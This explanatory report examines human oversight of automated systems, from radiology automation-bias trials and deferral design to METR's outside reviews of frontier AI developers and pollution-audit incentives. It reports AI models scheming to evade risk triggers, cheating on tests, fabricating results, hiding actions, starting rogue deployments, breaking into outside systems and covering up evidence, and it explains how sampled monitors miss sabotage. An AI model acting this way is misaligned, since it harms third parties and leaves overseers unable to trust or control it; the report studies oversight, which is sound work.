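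The best arrangement is probably to apply fixed rules first, then defer the most dangerous kinds of decisions, and use most of the remaining reviews for the cases with the highest expected loss and a few for random checks. If the triggers together select more cases than people can review, the hospital has to raise the risk threshold again.

A scheming model would defeat most of these triggers, because it could report a low risk for the decisions it had tampered with. The company using it would have to rely on triggers that the model cannot influence, such as the type of action, the amount of money involved or a random draw. Random checks can easily miss rare tampering. With 6 checks a day among the 880 orders that the hospital's system rates below 5%, the hospital would have only an even chance of drawing at least one of 100 tampered orders. The clinician who drew it would still have to notice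 that something was wrong.

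## How well people decide the cases handed to them

Passing a case to a person prevents errors only if the person decides that case better than the system would have. Triggers select orders that are harder than most, so a clinician's average error rate doesn't show whether this is true. Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening, where a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows which decision was right.

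### A trial in which AI decided how many radiologists read each scan

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to look at the software's marks on suspicious areas only after finishing their own reading.

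*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. The follow-up paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), reports the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

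| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists in the trial found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. These extra detections would be worth less if they were mostly harmless tumours, so the trial also measured the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings. It was designed to show that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction.

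This is strong evidence for the whole arrangement but weaker evidence about deferral. A radiologist read every scan, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. The trial also introduced the scores, the marks and the single readings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The radiologists' judgment seems to have mattered. The software flagged about 1% of scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need the final say to keep false alarms down. The value of those decisions also depends on how many of the women they did not recall had cancer.

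### When the system's suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

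| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in ordinary practice, because real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. It also had no comparison with unaided reading, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. The radiologists might have misread some of the 12 scans even without the aid.

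Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Automation bias in action*. They had 10 readers from Britain's breast-screening programme examine 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On the 14 healthy scans where the AI raised a false alarm, they did better with it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The study was small, and the AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases by design, so these figures do not predict how many cancers a real programme would miss.

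The effect also occurs outside mammography and varies between readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans. When the AI pointed to aneurysms that were not there, the share of scans rated as clear fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

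People can also be more sceptical of AI than of each other. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them the source raised their rate of correcting errors from 13.6% to 19.1%. Their final decisions were still less accurate when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than they could correct.

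These results are compatible with MASAI, because an AI that is usually right can improve people's decisions overall while making them worse in the few cases it gets wrong. A good deferral trigger selects the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong, so a suggestion that helps a radiologist with ordinary scans could mislead a clinician who sees only the doubtful ones.

Training may not stop wrong AI advice from misleading doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

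### Alert fatigue, lost skill and late handovers

Alert fatigue sets in when people get so many false alarms that they stop taking them seriously. Sánchez cites an outside check of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, or roughly seven for every true one. The researchers did not measure clinicians' attention, but a nurse who had seen seven false alarms in a row might well dismiss the eighth. A deferral trigger that mostly sends clinicians harmless orders carries the same risk.

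People may also lose skill when a system does part of their work. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before they began using it and 22.4% in the three months after. Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and nobody knows whether it lasted. If the doctors did lose skill, deferral would make the problem worse over time, because the system would take the easy cases that keep people in practice.

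Finally, a person may receive a case too late to understand it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists reduced awareness of the situation among the side effects of automation, along with over-reliance and loss of skill. If a distracted driver takes ten seconds to refocus, a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 300 metres in that time. A medication order or an AI agent's command to delete a database can usually wait, so in those settings the system should stop until the person has caught up. If the system keeps acting during the handover, as a car must, the developer can't count on the person to prevent harm in the first few seconds.

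### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad systems look acceptable. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents Green examined, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

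Green's first objection is that people are bad at deciding the cases handed to them. London police who checked matches from a face-recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

The other objection is that oversight gives agencies and suppliers a false sense of security and someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green recommends improving or abandoning any system that needs frequent overrides.

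*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the concern that oversight can legitimise imperfect systems, but argues that the useful question is when oversight works. There is evidence that it sometimes does. MASAI's radiologists worked well with AI under a carefully designed procedure, and Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors. It is therefore too strong to say that people cannot oversee algorithms, though there is good evidence against assuming that they can.

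Green's objections also apply less to some kinds of deferral than to others, because they concern people who judge an algorithm's output on a particular case. Under the hospital's rule for children, the system makes no suggestion and the clinician decides as before, so there is no output to rubber-stamp. The objections apply fully to doubtful adult orders if clinicians see the system's dose and only have to approve it.

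Green, who does not want to leave decisions to machines, would require an agency to publish evidence that both an algorithm and any human oversight of it work, and to get public approval, before using the algorithm. Applied to a safety case, this rule would require evidence for the claim that "a clinician will catch the error", and a reviewer could refuse to sign off without it. But public approval can create false confidence if nobody examines the evidence closely, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

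### When the system is better than the person checking it

In some tasks, AI already matches or exceeds the people who would check it. In 2023 AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported a Swedish study in which AI alone did as well as two radiologists. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but most of that advantage disappeared when a doctor decided how to use its advice. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the gap between doctors and AI on such cases may now be wider.

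Under the deferral rule, a case should not go to someone who is more likely than the system to get it wrong. A less accurate person might still be useful as a checker, however, by correcting the system only when it is clearly wrong. Let the system err in a share *p* of cases. The checker corrects a share *k* of those errors, but also spoils a share *h* of the decisions that were right. If all errors are equally bad, checking reduces errors only when

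*p* × *k* > (1 − *p*) × *h*.

Suppose the checker catches 30% of the system's errors. The better the system becomes, the fewer mistakes the checker can afford:

| System's error rate | Share of correct decisions the checker can spoil before checking does harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 0.30% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% |

At a 1% error rate, a clinician who checked 10,000 orders would correct 30 of the 100 errors. If the clinician also wrongly changed 0.5% of the 9,900 correct orders, that would add about 50 new errors. When a system is highly accurate, people's general expertise is a weaker reason to involve them, but they can still help when they have information the system lacks, such as that a patient cannot swallow tablets.

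The case for a human decision may then rest on accountability. A person refused parole or a welfare payment may reasonably want someone to explain the decision, reconsider it and answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that accountability requires the system to respond to human reasons and its behaviour to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. Naming a manager who can neither understand nor influence the system, or a clerk who has half a minute per case, does not make the system accountable.

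The person deciding may also be in an unfair legal position. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

An organisation that chooses human decisions for the sake of accountability should be open about the extra errors this causes. If people err in 3% of cases and the system in 1%, the choice leads to 200 more errors in every 10,000 decisions. A society might accept that in criminal sentencing, where being judged by a person has value in itself, but it is much harder to defend for drug doses. A hospital could instead hold its medical director responsible for the system as a whole, since the director can change the triggers or switch the system off.

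### Designing the human step

The hospital should measure its clinicians on deferred orders, because their error rate across all orders may be misleading. For each deferred order, the system can record the dose it would have chosen without showing it to the clinician. A senior pharmacist grades both doses without knowing which one the system chose. With 60 deferred orders a day, the hospital would have 1,800 pairs after a month. If clinicians erred in 10% and the system would have erred in 15%, deferral would have led to 90 fewer errors, before accounting for the time clinicians spent on review.

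The hospital should also compare results by type of order. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses. If clinicians do worse than the system on one type of order, the hospital could send those orders to a specialist, or let the system decide them if the system's safety case covers that type.

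Real errors may be too rare to show whether a reviewer is still paying attention, so the hospital can insert test orders with known mistakes and intercept them before they reach a patient. At one test order a day, collecting 50 results for a clinician would take about seven weeks. If the clinician caught 35 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. The test orders should resemble the system's real mistakes, since catching a tenfold overdose is weak evidence that someone would notice a slightly high dose of blood thinner. Test orders may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common. MASAI showed radiologists the risk scores for a related reason, to encourage them to search harder where cancer was more likely.

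A cap on each person's workload should be based on the same measurements. The queue-based rule from Saketos and colleagues accounts for waiting but not for the mistakes experts make when rushed. The hospital should set its cap below the point where its clinicians' error rate starts to rise. Workload also depends on how long each case takes. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for scans with no AI prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026).

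The hardest choice is whether clinicians should see the system's suggestion. If they err in a share *a* of orders when the suggestion is right and a share *b* when it is wrong, their overall error rate with the suggestion is

(1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*.

Suppose *a* is 2%, *b* is 40%, and clinicians who do not see the suggestion err in 10% of orders. On orders where the system has a 5% risk of error, showing the suggestion cuts the clinicians' error rate to 3.9%, lower than either achieves alone. On orders with a 30% risk, it raises their error rate to 13.4%. The break-even point is a risk of about 21%, so the hospital should show the suggestion for moderately doubtful orders and hide it for those above that risk. This point depends on how easily the hospital's clinicians are swayed, and it changes if orders that are hard for the system are also hard for them.

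Clinicians can also choose a dose before seeing the system's. Green, despite his general pessimism, cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, recommends the same order of work in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and calls it "the cheapest available protection" against being anchored by someone else's answer. Pesapane also wants radiologists to record every disagreement, which would show a department where its system fails. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD went further and never showed radiologists the AI's result while they were reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that if the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint meeting even when no radiologist had selected it.

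Hiding the suggestion is harder when an AI agent needs approval to act, because the reviewer has to know the proposed action. The company can still withhold the model's argument for the action until the reviewer has examined the command and its likely effects. This precaution matters more for frontier models, because in DeepMind's own test they often swayed people's decisions without being detected.

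## What outside reviewers are able to find out

An outside reviewer of a frontier model usually depends on its developer for the model, the test results and the chance to question staff, whereas a clinician who doubts a medication order can examine the patient. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public evidence of how much a reviewer can learn from such access, because METR lists what it saw, what it disputed and what Anthropic changed in response.

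### Three reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments

METR's pilot, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR published a *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and a *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May, on the danger that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate scientific research. Anthropic argued each time that the risk was very low.

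| | 2025 pilot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time METR had | About ten weeks | Three weeks | About seven weeks |
| What it saw beyond the public report | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, interview with one employee | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | An internal review, the staff survey's questions, some data on the pace of research |
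| Was the model in public use? | Yes | Yes, for weeks | Yes, for months |
| METR's view of the argument | Mostly adequate | Weak in several places | Inadequate |
| METR's view of the risk | Agreed it was low | Agreed it was very low | Agreed it was very low |

Unlike the team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case, METR could question the developer throughout. During the pilot, it sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave things out, and people who monitor its reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible,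 and revised parts of its report.

METR still thought Opus 4 might act on harmful aims almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to catch. METR considered this unlikely to lead to serious sabotage because the model's abilities were so limited.

By March, METR had less confidence in Anthropic's tests for harmful aims. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which weakens evidence from their behaviour. METR also knew of misconduct that made it suspect the tests had missed more. In ability tests, for example, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in 5, although it cautioned that the comparison was not rigorous. It also wanted Anthropic to state the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards.

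METR's other main objection in March was that Anthropic had offered little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6, with better software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher in that time.

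METR examined the same survey more closely for its May review and found it worse than it had seemed. One of the five had never directly answered the question when Anthropic followed up, but Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. The survey was also too crude to rule out a danger. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so people who put the chance at 40% and at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. The wording also made low answers more likely, because it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

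METR also found a gap in the reasoning that a better survey would not have closed. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But a model could greatly speed up AI development by writing code, running experiments and analysing results while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk, relying largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests had shown no sign that the model could automate research, and nobody had credibly reported it doing so during months of public use.

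Months of public use can reassure someone reviewing a model after release, but a person deciding whether to release it has no such evidence. METR said that, based on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion and would have asked for much more information. A reviewer with the power to block the release in February would therefore have had good reason to delay it, even though the model later seemed safe in this respect. Compulsory review would sometimes cause this kind of delay.

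### Why METR published original and updated versions

Anthropic revised its reports while METR was still reviewing them, so METR wrote two versions of its review in both March and May. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated version covers Anthropic's revisions. METR recommends that readers use the original, and it promised a further review if the published report differed in ways that affected its opinion.

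In March, METR removed two significant and six minor criticisms from its review after Anthropic revised its draft. Publishing only the updated review would have hidden most of what METR had found and made Anthropic's first draft look stronger than it was. Publishing only the original would have been unfair to Anthropic, since some of the criticisms no longer applied. METR did not publish its earlier draft of the pilot review, but it disclosed that significant issues had fallen from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine.

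Reviewers may drop criticisms even when a model has not become safer. In May, METR dropped two criticisms because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and describe more accurately what the survey had asked. Neither correction would make the survey a better measure of what Opus 4.6 could do. Both versions of METR's review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

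### What four companies let METR publish

In February and March 2026 METR tried a broader kind of review, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published the results as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done.

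METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then chose the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself, and no company had a right to approve it or control its conclusions. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. METR had less freedom in its March and May reviews of Anthropic, which Anthropic had the right to veto but never did.

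A company could still influence the report without changing its text. Until it approved any disclosures, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR also admits that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, was slow to contest redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. It did this partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and other arrangements might have produced no report. But a customer would learn little from this report about which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

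### The inquiry into the Claude break-ins

METR's work with Anthropic took on a different purpose after Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an outside partner built the tests and that Claude was told it had no internet access, although a faulty set-up had connected it. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. It found a fourth in August, when it was collecting transcripts for METR and noticed a group that its first search had missed, so the outside inquiry proved useful before METR reported anything.

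That fourth break-in also weakens an earlier piece of evidence. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The break-in didn't contradict this record of public use, because it happened in a test that ran without the usual safeguards. But Anthropic didn't learn of it for about seven months, which shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed and makes a lack of known incidents less reassuring.

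Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An outsider would want to check this result because Anthropic designed both stages and used Claude to judge other versions of Claude.

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent inquiry. METR had apparently published no findings by early December. Its list of updates contained none in late November, and its home page featured none on 5 December. Until METR reports, the public has only Anthropic's explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning by its models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of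 a narrow task.

When METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, it received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. These records let METR study the agents' behavior in detail and explain much of what they had done. But its scope excluded earlier episodes during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs, so METR could not judge whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in or had fixed its cause.

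A separate incident became known because an outside body ran the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. The institute published the incident on 4 August without needing the developer to discover it first. But its test had also caused the harm, so independent testers need strong containment of their own. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

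### Limits on what reviewers can learn

Access can vary widely even within a single risk report. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It had extensive internal data for the section on automated research. Its other review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers called it "relatively lightweight". Both reviews carry METR's name, so a reader has to check the access statement to see how far to rely on each. Reviewers can also lack the expertise to use what they receive. In May, METR did not investigate whether automation of AI research would come before dangerous automation in fields such as biology, because it lacked the specialists to judge.

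Lack of time narrows an inquiry. METR had planned to interview several Anthropic employees during the pilot to check the company's answers to its checklist, but it managed only one. Suppose one in ten of the relevant employees knew of a false answer and would say so. One interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of revealing it, whereas 15 interviews would have a chance of

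1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%.

The real chance was probably lower, because Anthropic had asked for volunteers, and someone with bad news might not have come forward.

METR had more time for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly six person-months on a single question. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. More time would not necessarily narrow that range much, because the results also depended on METR's choice of method. Analyzing only Anthropic's models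 gave 1.9, while including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Even a thorough review can come too late. By the time of METR's May review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the review did not apply to it. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but its reviews of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6 appeared when the public was already using the model.

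The developer also produces most of the evidence. During the pilot, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into newer models. In March, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the company's experiments on covert sabotage had flaws in its method. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they led METR to suspect that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

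A statement that monitors have found nothing is especially hard to assess. In March, METR urged Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If a monitor checks a random tenth of sessions and a model commits sabotage in five of them, the chance that the monitor looks at none of the five is

0.9⁵ = 59%.

A reviewer who reads only that "monitoring found no sabotage" could easily overestimate how much this rules out.

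The system under test may also differ from the one in use. METR could not verify from outside that its access was enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen, or that no special tools gave the model hidden abilities, so it used a checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm both. A tested system can also have fewer restrictions than the one in use. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so its results show what the model might do if those safeguards failed, not how often a customer would see such behaviour.

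Finally, readers cannot check evidence that the developer has removed. This was a minor problem in March, when METR compared the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its report with the public version and found that they had little influence on its conclusions. It had become a major problem by November, when Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It added that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation, which would make other experts want to see it.

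Wording can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers could not check this wording without the private version, which put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

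### Better access and what it costs

The most direct remedy for partial access is to let reviewers use the real model and read unredacted evidence in a secure setting, usually the developer's offices and computers. METR tried this in early 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only read Anthropic's description of its monitors would probably not have found them. But a reviewer who works on the developer's premises can lose access at any time unless a contract or law protects that access.

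Secure access also makes a review harder for other experts to check. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer colleagues can point out a mistake. During the pilot, METR initially had to restrict Anthropic's report to a small team and could share it with the rest of its core staff only later.

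An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and used up substantial credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A developer can therefore reasonably cite leaks as a reason to limit access, though it could address much of the concern by keeping the most sensitive material on its own machines.

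Controlled disclosure would reduce the problem of redactions by giving different readers different amounts of detail. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR has suggested that when developers cannot publish sensitive findings, they could share them with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A second reviewer could then read the full evidence and say publicly whether it supports the first reviewer's conclusion. Developers can also summarise what they remove. In the pilot, Anthropic followed METR's suggestion to add some detail about the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 to its public report. But every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. METR also warns that a duty to disclose risks could discourage developers from looking for them. Requiring specified tests, whatever the developer expected to find, would limit this effect.

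Continuous review is the best remedy for reviews that come too late. METR designed its four-company exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to public releases, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Regular review can catch a dangerous model while only staff are using it, and reviewers can build on what they already know about the company. But it also takes more of the developer's time and makes reviewers more dependent on a good relationship with the company. Fixed terms for access and publication would reduce the pressure on reviewers to be agreeable in order to be invited back.

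Verifiable records would help show that the tested system is the one in use. The reviewer could record a cryptographic hash of the model it tested, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the model would almost certainly change the code. Someone with access to the developer's servers could later calculate the code for the model in use and compare the two. The fourth hospital could ask its supplier for the same check after every update. A matching code shows only that the model is the same, so the record would also have to list the system's instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, and whether it had internet access. An accurate record of internet access would have helped Anthropic find all four break-ins in its first search.

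Such records are expensive to keep for hundreds of millions of transcripts, many of which may contain private or commercially sensitive material. The records also need protection from the models. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should treat the tools they use to observe these systems as critical to security. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident records for their highest assurance level, which in January they considered infeasible. A developer could start more modestly by having an outside body store the hash and settings of each tested model where neither the developer's staff nor its agents could alter them.

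## Who pays reviewers, who checks them and how many there are

A reviewer with full access can still go easy on the developer that pays it, and nobody has to lie for this to happen. Suppose five honest reviewers apply slightly different standards, and each independently has a 30% chance of approving a borderline system. If the developer can sound out all five before hiring one, the chance that at least one would approve is

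1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

All five reviewers give sincere opinions, but letting the developer choose among them makes approval nearly three times as likely. Over time, lenient reviewers also win more contracts, and strict ones have to soften or find other work.

A reviewer's own judgment may shift too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

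### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested whether better incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

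The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit |
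| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at plants under the ordinary system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

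Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's pollution was within a limit. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

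Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). A few very dirty plants influenced this figure, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Water pollution fell, but the new system had no clear effect on air pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose.

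Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, compared with under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

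Gujarat introduced random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks by academics in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the new rules as only part of what the experiment tested, so the measured effects may not fully apply to the system Gujarat adopted.

### What would carry over to frontier AI

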